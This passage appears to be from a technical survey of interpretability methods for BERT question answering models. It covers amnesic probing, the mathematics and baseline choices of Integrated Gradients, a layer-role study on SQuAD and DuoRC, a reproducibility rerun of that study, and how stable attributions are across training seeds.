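Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words, but the start of a phrase does not, even though a probe finds it with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removing the property. Removing dependency information meant removing almost the entire space, and random removal was nearly as destructive, so that result is weak evidence about whether dependencies matter.

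In a further control, the model was given back the correct labels and its output layer was retrained. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech and named entities but only to 74% for dependencies, so removing the dependency information had also removed other information.

They repeated the removal at each layer and got an order that only partly matched Tenney's. Named entities mattered most in the late layers, as the pipeline account predicts. But part of speech, which should come early, also mattered most in layer 11, where removing it lowered performance by 41 points. When the words were masked, as in pretraining, the important layers changed. For part of speech they were around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read the property accurately only towards the end of the network. Evidently, the model does not always depend on information in the layers where it is easy to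 read.

Amnesic probing has limits that Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes partly recover the property. It may also remove other information that correlates with the property. Their experiments concern word prediction, not question answering. To test van Aken's third phase in the same way, one would take a middle layer of a SQuAD model, remove the directions that distinguish supporting facts from other sentences, and run the remaining layers. One would then check whether the start and end scores of the right answer fall more than they do after removing random directions.

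## Integrated Gradients and the roles of layers

Elazar and colleagues measured what a model depends on by removing information from its hidden states. Integrated Gradients instead moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real text and divides the change in the output among the parts of the input. Ramnath and colleagues applied it to each layer of BERT and used the scores to assign the layers roles in answering a question. Their conclusions depend heavily on the choice of baseline and on how they combined hundreds of numbers per word into one score.

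### The formula

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly. It fails as a measure of importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1. The same can happen in a confident question answering model, where a slight change to a clue word barely affects a start probability that is already close to 1.

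Their solution is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. For an output F, the score of the i-th input number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is how far the i-th number moves.

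The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the running example, the start probability of "to" at position 13 is 0.72. If it were 0.02 for the baseline input, the scores would add up to 0.70.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Potts's lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, break Integrated Gradients into five operations: choosing the values of α, building an input for each, computing the gradients, averaging them, and multiplying by the distance from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) and using more steps if they don't. This check catches numerical errors,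 but the scores can add up even when the baseline is a poor choice.

### A worked example

In the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the two variables could stand for two clues in a passage, either of which is enough to answer the question. At the input (1, 1), both clues are present.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
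| Integrated Gradients from (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1) the variables sum to 2, well into the flat part of the function, so the gradient is zero and neither clue gets any credit. The path from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α). Along it, the output rises with a slope of 1 in each variable until α reaches 0.5 and is flat after that, so the average gradient is 0.5 and each clue gets half the credit. With five steps, each clue would score only 0.4, because two of the five points lie in the rising half. With 25 steps, each scores 0.48.

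With the baseline (0, 1), the second clue is already present and the output is 1 along the whole path, so both scores are 0. They still satisfy completeness because their sum equals the change in output, which is also 0.

Both baselines are mathematically valid. The first compares having both clues with having neither, while the second measures what the first clue adds when the second clue is already present. To interpret the scores, a reader also needs to know which baseline was used.

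Sundararajan and colleagues argue mathematically that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight-line path always gives equal scores to two variables that play the same role and have the same values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four repaired versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). These results concern the formula for a given baseline, so they don't help anyone choose between (0, 0) and (0, 1).

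### Applying the method to each layer

Ramnath and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for two epochs on SQuAD 1.1 and, separately, on the SelfRC part of DuoRC. To score a layer, they treated everything below it as a black box that supplies vectors, and everything from that layer up to the answer as the function F. For the sixth layer, for example, the input to F is the hidden states from the fifth.

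The procedure for each layer is as follows:

1. Set the baseline to a vector of zeros for every word.
2. Compute the gradients at 50 evenly spaced points between the zeros and the actual vectors.
3. Average the gradients and multiply them by the actual vectors.
4. Take the Euclidean norm of each passage word's results (the square root of the sum of their squares), which gives one number per word.
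5. Divide by the total, so that the numbers for all passage words add up to 1.

Applied to a layer, Integrated Gradients produces a distribution of importance over the passage words. By the tenth layer, each word's hidden state has taken in information from the whole sequence, so a high score for a word means that the answer depends heavily on the vector at that position, not necessarily on the word itself.

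They first compared the layers' distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no words in common. They averaged it over 1,000 examples per dataset. When they kept only the two highest-scoring words in each layer, the divergence between layers ranged from 0.08 to 0.72 on SQuAD and from 0.23 to 0.89 on DuoRC. When they removed those two words instead, the divergence never exceeded 0.28. They concluded that a layer's top words reflect its function and that importance is spread almost evenly over the rest.

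Some of this contrast comes from the calculation itself. Suppose two layers each give equal weight to their top two words. The divergence is 0.5 if they share one of these words and 1 if they share neither, even if the words that narrowly missed the top two scored almost as high. Large differences between the top words are therefore easy to get and don't by themselves show that layers have different functions.

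### The roles they found

Ramnath and colleagues then took the five highest-scoring words in each layer and counted how many belonged to each of three categories. Answer words are those in the answer span. Question words are passage words that also occur in the question. Context words lie within five words of the answer.

Towards the upper layers, the top five included fewer question words and more answer words. The paper also reports a growing share of context words, although on DuoRC that share falls through several of the upper layers before jumping in the last one. Ramnath uses these counts to distinguish early layers, which connect the question with the passage, from later layers, which focus on the answer and the words around it.

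The paper illustrates this with the question "Why was Polonia relegated from the country's top flight in 2013?", whose answer is "disastrous financial situation". The first three layers gave high scores to "Polonia", "relegated" and "because", but "disastrous" and "situation" scored highly in all six layers shown, the first three and the last three. On average, too, answer words are more common than question words among the top five even in the first layer, on both datasets, so early and late layers differ only in degree.

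The categories also overlap. In the running example, the five words before the answer are "It is important to us", so "important" is both a question word and a context word, and a high score for it would fit either role. The method also scores only passage words. The claim that early layers connect the question with the passage is therefore based on high scores for passage words that match the question, not on a measurement of information flow between the two texts.

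Van Aken and colleagues had placed the matching of question and passage in much later layers. Ramnath and colleagues also plotted the hidden states for one SQuAD question using t-SNE, which maps vectors onto a flat plot and tries to keep neighbouring ones close together. Question, context and answer words were mixed together in layer 4, and the question words moved away from the other two groups in the later layers. This fits Ramnath's account better than van Aken's, but it is a single example.

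When a question asks "how many" or "how much", other numbers in the passage could distract the model. The most surprising result is that the share of the passage's numbers ranked among the top five words rose between the first layer and the last, from 5.6% to 15.5% on SQuAD (799 questions) and from 12.9% to 22.6% on DuoRC (310 questions). The researchers had expected the model to consider numbers early on and not at the end. Yet it gave exactly the right answer to 87.35% of these questions on SQuAD and 53.5% on DuoRC. On SQuAD, its average confidence was 86.5% for quantity questions whose passages contained more than one number, compared with 80.4% for other kinds of questions.

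In one example, the correct answer was "eight", but the later layers also gave high scores to "four" and "second". The vectors for "eight" and "four" stayed close together on the maps for all 12 layers, and the researchers could not find the layer in which the model distinguishes them. They did not explain how accuracy can stay high while the focus on confusing words increases.

The way they counted may be part of the explanation. The answer to a "how many" question is usually a number too, and they don't report excluding it from the ratio. If a passage contains six numbers and only the correct one is among the top five words, the ratio is already 17%. Some of the increase may therefore be the general rise in the importance of answer words, measured on a subset of questions. This can't explain "four" and "second", but the use of the norm might.

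### What the norm leaves out

Integrated Gradients gives a score to each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector. A positive score means the number raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative score means it lowered it. Researchers have to combine these scores into one per word, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that earlier studies used both the mean and the Euclidean norm. The mean and the sum keep the sign, but the norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

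The following table uses invented scores for vectors with only two numbers.

| Word | Scores | Sum | Norm | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight | +0.4, +0.3 | +0.7 | 0.5 | 25% |
| four | −0.4, −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 25% |
| season | +0.8, −0.6 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 50% |

The sums add up to 0.2, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. In the last column, "eight" and "four" look equally important, although one supports the answer and the other counts against it. "Season" looks twice as important as either, although its two effects mostly cancel out.

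A distracting number could easily have a negative effect. Since the start probabilities add up to 1, anything that raises the start score of "four" lowers the start probability of "eight". The vector for "four" would then matter to the prediction simply because "four" is a rival candidate. A model can weigh several candidates in its last layers and still choose correctly, and the norm would mark all of them as important. Signed scores could test this explanation, but Ramnath and colleagues report only the norm.

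The norm has legitimate uses. *XU-RS* (2026) uses a related method to explain the uncertainty of language models, and ranks words by their norms. It checks the calculation with the signed sum instead, because the norms are not expected to add up to the change in the output.

### Zeros and in-between vectors

For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, which is a valid input that people also see as empty. They defend using a vector of zeros for text models, though they acknowledge it is not a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents the extreme of unimportance, and they report that it works well in practice.

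In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, however, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) applied Integrated Gradients to a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD and saw no "discernible pattern" in the scores. They suspected that zero was an unsuitable baseline for word vectors. The lack of a visible pattern is weak evidence that the scores are unfaithful, because the model's actual computation may also be messy, but they also ran a test in which they knew the right answer.

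For this test, they trained a small network to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence. Its first layer filters out the irrelevant digits and a recurrent layer counts the rest, so the hidden states of all the counted digits should get equal credit. The scores from Integrated Gradients diverged from this ideal by an average of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The average for the researchers' own masking method was 0.00. The network was tiny and very different from BERT, but the test involved hidden states, as Ramnath's analysis does, and it shows that Integrated Gradients can misplace credit among them.

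The points between the baseline and the real input are also a problem. Halfway along the path, each word's vector is half its real value, which matches no actual word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that these points can lie far from any real word. The model never learned to process them, so its gradients there may not reflect how it treats real text.

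Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined the gradients along the path from baseline to input in LLaMA-3.2, a generative model. Like Ramnath and colleagues, they used a zero baseline and the Euclidean norm. In their example, "Columbia" in the prompt should get the credit for the prediction "liberal", but Integrated Gradients gave most of it to the first few tokens. About 1% of the way from zero to the real text, the gradients were very large and fell almost entirely on those early tokens, so these gradients dominated the total. At intermediate points, words such as "and" often had the highest values.

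Liu and colleagues identify the cause as generative models' tendency to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text. BERT may behave differently, and their view of the right explanation rests on a judgement about meaning. But their diagnostic is easy to repeat by plotting the gradients at each of Ramnath's 50 steps, which would show whether the scores come mainly from points close to zero.

### Other paths and other baselines

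Sanyal and Ren replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Their method starts from the actual word and picks a suitable word from among its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts that neighbour's vector so that every coordinate lies between those of the actual word and the baseline (the padding token, which normally fills unused space), and repeats the process from the adjusted point. They tested the method on three models and three sets of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and it did better than other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations.

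Enguehard (2023) pointed out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that even if each in-between vector resembles a real word, changing all the words at once may produce a sentence with a different meaning. The paper's method therefore changes one word at a time and leaves the others as they are. It also uses the mask token as the baseline, because pretraining teaches the model to treat it as a missing word.

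The table shows how far BERT's confidence in its predictions on short film reviews fell after the top 20% of words were removed. This measure is called comprehensiveness, and higher values are better.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.393 | 0.392 |

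Sanyal and Ren's path beats the straight line with a padding baseline, but the straight line does better with a mask baseline in 26 of Enguehard's 27 comparisons across models, datasets and measures. The discretized path's earlier advantage thus came largely from a poor baseline. Enguehard points out that this weakens the argument that the in-between vectors are the main problem.

The sequential method is slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring 2,000 long reviews took about five days for BERT. Its scores also no longer add up to the difference between the real input and a fully masked one. For instance, in the worked example, if each clue starts from zero while the other stays at 1, both get a score of 0, as they do with the plain gradient. When a passage contains the same clue twice, a method that changes one word at a time can miss both occurrences.

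Neither study tested question answering, but Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) did in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, using a BERT model and 950 questions from SQuAD. Their method builds its path by marking evenly spaced points on the straight line and then picking a real word near each one. They computed scores separately for the start and end of the answer and masked the top-scoring half of the tokens. Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when only the top-scoring tokens remain, so lower values are better.

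| Method | Comprehensiveness (start / end) | Sufficiency (start / end) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.732 / 0.738 | 0.472 / 0.491 |
| Discretized | 0.724 / 0.735 | 0.523 / 0.531 |
| Uniform discretized | 0.742 / 0.751 | 0.446 / 0.468 |

On SQuAD, Sanyal and Ren's discretized path does slightly worse than the straight line and the new path does slightly better, but the differences in comprehensiveness are only about 0.01. The sum of the new path's scores also differs from the total that completeness requires by a median of 19% to 20%, compared with 37% to 38% for Sanyal and Ren's path. Both errors are far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues consider acceptable. So far, there is little evidence that a more complicated path is worth using for question answering.

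The case for the mask token as a baseline is stronger, but it depends on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model trained on masked text throughout, and argues that ordinary generative models have no such baseline. A BERT question answering model falls in between, because its pretraining used mask tokens but its fine-tuning did not. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compares eight versions of Integrated Gradients that differ in the baseline, the number of steps, and whether the output is a probability or a raw score. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zero, mask, padding and average vectors as possible baselines for RoBERTa and warns that only a suitable one gives reliable scores. A study that reports only that it used Integrated Gradients therefore omits most of the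 details of its method.

### Baselines inside the network

These remedies do not transfer directly to Ramnath's analysis because the inputs above the first layer are hidden states, which have no mask token and no vocabulary of real examples for a path to stay close to. One could instead use the hidden states produced by a masked passage as the baseline. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) takes a similar approach to scoring an intermediate layer. It defines the path in the model's actual input and lets the lower layers compute the hidden states along it. Every hidden state it uses is therefore one that those layers can produce, which Ramnath's straight line from zero does not guarantee.

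Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, tested several baselines inside BERT-base. Their method measures how much each token's input vector to a layer contributes to each token's output vector. They calculated this for the layer as a whole, and again by combining separate scores for the attention heads and for the rest of the layer. They measured how closely the two calculations agreed on 1,700 sentences from a standard collection of parsed text.

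The baseline for the attention heads made the most difference. Results were best with the vector of the token being updated as the reference for all the others, which is at least a real hidden state. Changing the baseline for the part of the layer after attention affected the measure of disagreement by only about 0.001. Agreement between the two calculations shows that the method is consistent with itself, but not that it is faithful. Suzuki and colleagues concede that their straight paths may also pass through vectors unlike any the model has learned to handle.

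Suzuki and colleagues also describe a progression through the layers. In one sentence about a firm's falling income, contributions came mostly from neighbouring words in the layers near the input, from related phrases further away around layer 4, and from the whole sentence in layers 9 to 11. This sounds a little like Ramnath's account but does not confirm it, because the model was not fine-tuned for question answering and the scores explain each layer's output vectors rather than an answer. Suzuki and colleagues present the progression as an impression from one picture, which they have yet to quantify.

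## An independent repetition of the layer-role study

Gunjan Chhablani and colleagues reran the layer-role analysis of Ramnath and colleagues for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020, whose participants repeat the experiments of published papers. The challenge rejected their report, but their code, settings and result tables are public, as are their questions to Ramnath and colleagues and the replies. The rerun clearly reproduced the fall in question words, but it reproduced the other trends weakly or not at all. The replies include several choices that the paper had left out.

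### How the two studies differ

Both teams fine-tuned the same released BERT-base model for two epochs, with the same learning rate and batches of six examples. The original code, iitmnlp's *BERT-Analysis-RCQA*, extends Google's BERT scripts. Chhablani and colleagues wrote new scripts with the Hugging Face libraries and used Captum for Integrated Gradients.

| | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
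| Steps from the zero baseline to the real vectors | 50 | 25 |
| Questions behind the word counts | Whole development sets | 1,000 per dataset |
| Long passages | Windows start 128 tokens apart | Windows overlap by 128 tokens |
| F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | 88.73 | 88.51 |
| F1 on DuoRC (SelfRC) | 54.80 | 50.73 |

The repetition used a smaller sample and fewer steps because computing power was limited. Both teams gave the model at most 384 tokens at a time and split longer passages into overlapping windows, which matters mainly for DuoRC. SQuAD passages average about 150 tokens and usually fit into one window, but the average film plot in SelfRC has 660 and needs at least two. The repetition analysed only the best-scoring window for each question.

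DuoRC also had to be converted to the SQuAD format, which cannot represent the roughly 30% of SelfRC answers that are not in the plot. The original team dropped these questions from the training data but kept them in the development set. Chhablani and colleagues first dropped them from both. The resulting F1 was very high because so many development questions were gone, and they discarded that model. In the version they analysed, they kept questions without an answer in both sets, with an empty string as the answer. They removed from the training data only the questions whose listed answer could not be found in the plot.

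They also skipped a step in Google's scripts that cleans up each predicted answer and aligns it with the original text. They warn that this can change the scores significantly. On SQuAD the two models are nearly equal in quality anyway. On DuoRC the models differ by four points of F1 and were trained on different examples, so a disagreement there is harder to interpret.

### Which trends returned

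The rows in the two sets of tables do not match exactly. The original has 12 rows, labelled layer 0 to layer 11, and each row gives scores for the vectors entering that layer. Row 0 therefore describes the word vectors before any attention. The repetition has 13 rows, one for the embeddings and one each for layers 1 to 12. If these rows give scores for the vectors leaving each layer, layer 11 corresponds to the original's last row and layer 12 has no counterpart.

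Chhablani and colleagues write that they scored each layer's input, which would make the embedding row the extra one. But then the embedding row and layer 1 would describe the same vectors, and their shares of question words on DuoRC differ (24.0% and 19.2%), so the first reading is more likely. The following table compares the first and last rows of each study. The first three shares for each dataset are percentages of the five highest-scoring words, and the fourth is the percentage of the passage's numbers that reach the top five.

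| Dataset and share | Original, first to last row | Repetition, first to last row |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, question words | 22.9 to 12.0 | 22.5 to 10.4 |
| SQuAD, answer words | 27.0 to 34.6 | 38.1 to 42.9 |
| SQuAD, context words | 9.5 to 13.7 | 33.0 to 34.0 |
| SQuAD, numbers | 5.6 to 15.5 | 6.6 to 9.9 |
| DuoRC, question words | 17.9 to 6.0 | 24.0 to 8.7 |
| DuoRC, answer words | 35.1 to 44.4 | 11.8 to 12.9 |
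| DuoRC, context words | 27.5 to 33.7 | 9.4 to 11.8 |
| DuoRC, numbers | 12.9 to 22.6 | 35.0 to 53.0 |

Question words lose about half of their share or more in all four comparisons, regardless of how the layers are aligned. In both studies, their share on DuoRC does not fall steadily from the start. In the original it is 20.8% in layer 4, higher than in layer 0, and in the repetition it is back up to 22.0% in layer 5. Most of the decline comes after roughly the first five layers, so "early layers" only loosely describes where question words matter on this dataset.

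The share of answer words rises less in the repetition than in the original, by 4.8 percentage points instead of 7.6 on SQuAD and by 1.2 instead of 9.2 on DuoRC. The 1.2-point rise could easily be noise. Neither study gives margins of error, but if the share varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 1,000 questions would have a standard error of about 0.6 points.

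The share of context words hardly changes in the repetition. The one visible increase, on DuoRC, comes between the embedding row and layer 1. After that the share stays between 11.1% and 12.8%, so if layer 1 is the right starting point, it ends slightly lower than it began. In the original, the DuoRC share fell from 31.1% in layer 7 to 15.9% in layer 10 and then jumped to 33.7% in layer 11. The repetition shows no such jump under either alignment, and without the jump the original result would have been a decline. The repetition also lacks the original's brief rise in question words on SQuAD, from 12.3% to 18.9% in layer 8.

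The top five always has five places, so it also matters which words replaced the question words. In the repetition's DuoRC results, answer, context and question words together make up at most 45% of the top five in the first row and at most 33% in the last. At least two thirds of the top words in the last layer are therefore outside the answer, its surroundings and the question. The conclusion that later layers concentrate on the answer and its surroundings does not fit these figures. It fits the repetition's SQuAD results better, but there answer and context words were already prominent in the first row.

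### Numbers in the passage

The share of numbers rises in both studies, which at first sight confirms the puzzling trend that Ramnath and colleagues found for "how many" and "how much" questions. As on SQuAD, their DuoRC model was more confident on these questions than on others, averaging 95.2% when the passage contained several numbers, against 87.2%.

The DuoRC half of the repetition supports the finding. The share rises from 35.0% to 53.0% overall, though it reaches 53.7% in layer 8 and drops to 43.1% in layer 9. The published percentages also fit a sample of 310 questions, the number of quantity questions in the original.

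The SQuAD half is doubtful. Chhablani and colleagues also report the percentage of the top five words that are numbers, which on SQuAD is only 6.1% in the first row and 9.5% in the last. One would expect much higher values, since most of the answers are numbers and answer words make up about 40% of the top five in their SQuAD results. On DuoRC the values are 23.7% and 41.0%. All 13 of the SQuAD percentages are also multiples of 0.02, which fits an average over 1,000 questions with five words each but not one over the original's 799 quantity questions. The table may have come from the general sample of 1,000 questions by mistake. Nobody has confirmed this, but the doubt makes the SQuAD figures poor evidence about quantity questions.

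### Levels that look exchanged

In the table, the repetition and the original differ more strikingly in the levels of the shares than in how the shares change. The repetition's SQuAD figures for answer and context words (38.1% and 33.0% in the first row) resemble the original's DuoRC figures (35.1% and 27.5%). Its DuoRC figure for context words, 9.4%, is almost the same as the original's SQuAD figure of 9.5%. The figures are only partly swapped between datasets, because answer words on DuoRC start at 11.8% in the repetition, and the original has no answer-word figure that low on either dataset.

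Switched table labels in one of the studies could explain part of this. The original study's appendix repeats the answer shares under the same dataset names, but that doesn't rule out a switch, because a single mix-up in the underlying files would have affected both tables.

The empty DuoRC answers are another possible cause. If the model predicts no answer, no word can count as part of the answer or near it, so both shares are zero for that question. But about two thirds of the sampled questions would need empty predictions to bring the original's 35.1% and 27.5% down to the repetition's 11.8% and 9.4%. That is more than twice the proportion of SelfRC questions that lack an answer in the plot. Empty answers also can't explain the difference on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. Both explanations remain unproven. Someone with the original score files could probably test the first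 in an afternoon.

### Choices that the paper left out

Chhablani and colleagues had to ask the original authors about many details. Some of the replies affect what the results mean.

The authors computed separate scores for the start and end probabilities and added them. The published formula treats the answer as a single prediction and doesn't include this step. The sum therefore can't distinguish a word that strongly affects only the start of the answer from one that moderately affects both ends. If the scores were added before taking the norm, opposite effects would also cancel, so a component that raises the start probability by 0.3 and lowers the end probability by 0.3 would count as irrelevant.

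The "answer words" are the words in the model's predicted answer, whether or not it was correct. The paper mentions the predicted span in its introduction but does not specify that the counts use it. Using the predicted answer is sensible for explaining the model's behaviour, since a wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one. But a growing share of answer words does not show that the model is finding the correct answer. With an F1 of about 55 on DuoRC, many of those words belong to wrong answers.

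The authors treated stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "is") differently in different categories. They ignored them when looking for question words in the passage, because almost any passage contains "is" or "the", but counted them as context words and allowed them in the top five. In the running example, "What is important to us?", the passage words "is" and "to" just before the answer would count as context words but not as question words. The effect is noticeable because stopwords make up 11% to 20% of the top five on SQuAD, depending on the layer, according to the paper's appendix. Punctuation marks make up another 5% to 12%. A word that was both a question word and a context word counted in both categories.

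Words that BERT splits into pieces also have an advantage. The authors scored each piece separately and added the scores, so "empower", which has two pieces, would score twice as high as an unsplit word whose vector mattered as much as each piece. Rare names and technical terms, which often occur in answers, tend to split into several pieces. Averaging the piece scores would remove this advantage, and comparing the two versions would show how much of the answer share depends on it.

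The comparison of layers by Jensen-Shannon divergence used individual tokens, while the counts used whole words. The "top two" in the divergence analysis can therefore be two pieces of one word. The authors could not recall which logarithm they had used for the divergence, but the unit must be bits, because the paper reports values of 0.72 and 0.89 and the maximum with natural logarithms is 0.69.

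### A chance level for context words

A share of 10% or 30% means little unless we know how often context words would reach the top five by chance, which neither study reports. A window of five words on either side of the answer contains at most ten context words. If the top five were drawn at random from a passage of n words, the expected share of context words would therefore be about 10/n.

Ramnath and colleagues describe SQuAD passages as 100 to 300 words long, which gives a chance level of 10% for the shortest and 3% for the longest. DuoRC passages average 500 words, which gives 2%, but 3% may be more realistic because the model processes at most 384 tokens at a time.

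| | Chance level | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, context words | 3 to 10% | 9.5 to 13.7% | 33.0 to 34.0% |
| DuoRC, context words | 2 to 3% | 27.5 to 33.7% | 9.4 to 11.8% |

The original's first-layer share on SQuAD is thus within the range that chance could produce, and the last-layer share is not far above that range. The other values are clearly above chance, often several times higher. In the repetition, context words are about as far above chance in the first row as in the last, which suggests that the words near the answer matter throughout the network rather than mainly in the later layers.

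The estimate also bears on the apparent exchange of levels. Context words make up a larger part of a short passage, so by chance their share should be higher on SQuAD, which has shorter passages, than on DuoRC. The repetition shows this order and the original shows the reverse, which slightly favours the idea that the labels were switched in the original. However, a trained model need not follow the order expected by chance.

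Random drawing is a weak baseline because attention might be higher on words near the answer even in a network that has learned nothing about questions. A stricter control would be to repeat the counts for a BERT with random weights, as Merchant and colleagues did for probes.

### How a cut-off can create a difference

Chhablani and colleagues also repeated the divergence analysis and found similar patterns, with large differences between layers when they kept only the top two scores and small differences when they removed them. But they used the same cut-off as the original study, so any distortion it causes would affect both sets of results.

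An invented four-word passage where two layers distribute importance almost evenly shows most clearly how large the distortion can be.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, all scores | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Layer B, all scores | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Layer A, top two kept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer B, top two kept | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the two layers' scores for word i and mᵢ is their average, it is

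JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

For the full scores, every mᵢ is 0.25. Both halves of the formula have the same value, so the result is 0.52 × log₂(1.04) + 0.48 × log₂(0.96), or about 0.001 bits. The layers are practically identical, with a difference of 0.02 in each score. The cut leaves them with no words in common, which raises the divergence to 1 bit, the maximum.

Removing the top two words instead gives a low divergence in a passage of realistic length. Suppose 150 words have nearly equal scores and the two layers again disagree only about which two words score slightly higher. Each layer then keeps 148 words, 146 of them shared, and the divergence is about 2/148, or 0.014 bits. Two almost identical layers would thus produce the contrast that the paper reports, with a high value for the top words and a low one for the rest.

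The real layers differ more than this. On SQuAD, the divergence with the top two words removed ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, so even the less important words receive somewhat different scores in different layers. With only the top two kept, the lowest divergence was 0.08, so some pairs of layers agree closely on their top words. Near-ties broken at random would rarely produce such close agreement. The scores probably do contain real differences between layers, but the contrast between the two analyses can't show how large they are. Computing the divergence on the full distributions, or for a range of cut-offs, would avoid this problem.

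### Whether one training run is enough

Each study analysed a single fine-tuned model per dataset. The repetition is roughly a second run, but it also changed the software, the sample and the treatment of DuoRC, so nobody can tell which differences come from the random seed.

Similar F1 scores don't settle this. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and found that the variance in accuracy ranged from 0.07 for comparing questions to 18.22 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even where accuracy is stable, two models can reach the same answers from different words. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows mathematically that models which assign identical labels can have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The completeness of Integrated Gradients doesn't prevent its scores from differing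 between such models, because it fixes only their total.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured the disagreement for BERT. They fine-tuned two copies that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top, and used only texts where both copies gave the same prediction. Like the layer-role study, they used Integrated Gradients with the Euclidean norm. They compared the two copies' lists of the top 25% of tokens using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. As a control, they compared the first copy with a model whose added layers were untrained.

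| Texts to classify | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 46% | 41% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 53% | 49% |
| Whole film reviews | 65% | 37% |
| Biographies | 49% | 40% |

Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 50% share two thirds of their tokens, while two random lists would score about 14%. The trained models therefore agree far more than they would by chance. But on three of the four datasets, they agree only four to nine percentage points more than a trained model does with an untrained one. Much of the agreement must come from the text and the pretrained layers, which all of these models share. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may partly explain the disagreements. If several words in a review praise the film, one model can rely mostly on "superb" and another on "moving" and still make the same prediction.

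The effect of the random seed varies between tasks. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French, and kept only models of equal accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network to the words. For each text, they correlated every model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. When the name "John" or "James" alone determined the class, the correlations were close to 1. When one class was marked only by the absence of "John", the correlations for that class fell to about 0.7. Explanations were also more stable for classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics than for distinguishing news from opinion. The researchers attribute this to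 the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary.

Extractive question answering has no fixed telltale words, because the relevant words change with every question and passage. Its explanations might therefore be relatively unstable, but none of these experiments tested this. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), an earlier study of French press articles, found a stable alternative in a simple statistical model that uses hand-designed linguistic features, but this model was less accurate than CamemBERT.

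How much attributions differ between training runs also depends on the source of the randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks, varying only one source in each set: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On tabular data, different starting weights usually caused the most disagreement between attributions, including those from Integrated Gradients. On images, the three sources differed less. Fine-tuning starts only BERT's span head from random weights, so repeating it from one checkpoint leaves out what may be the largest source of variation.

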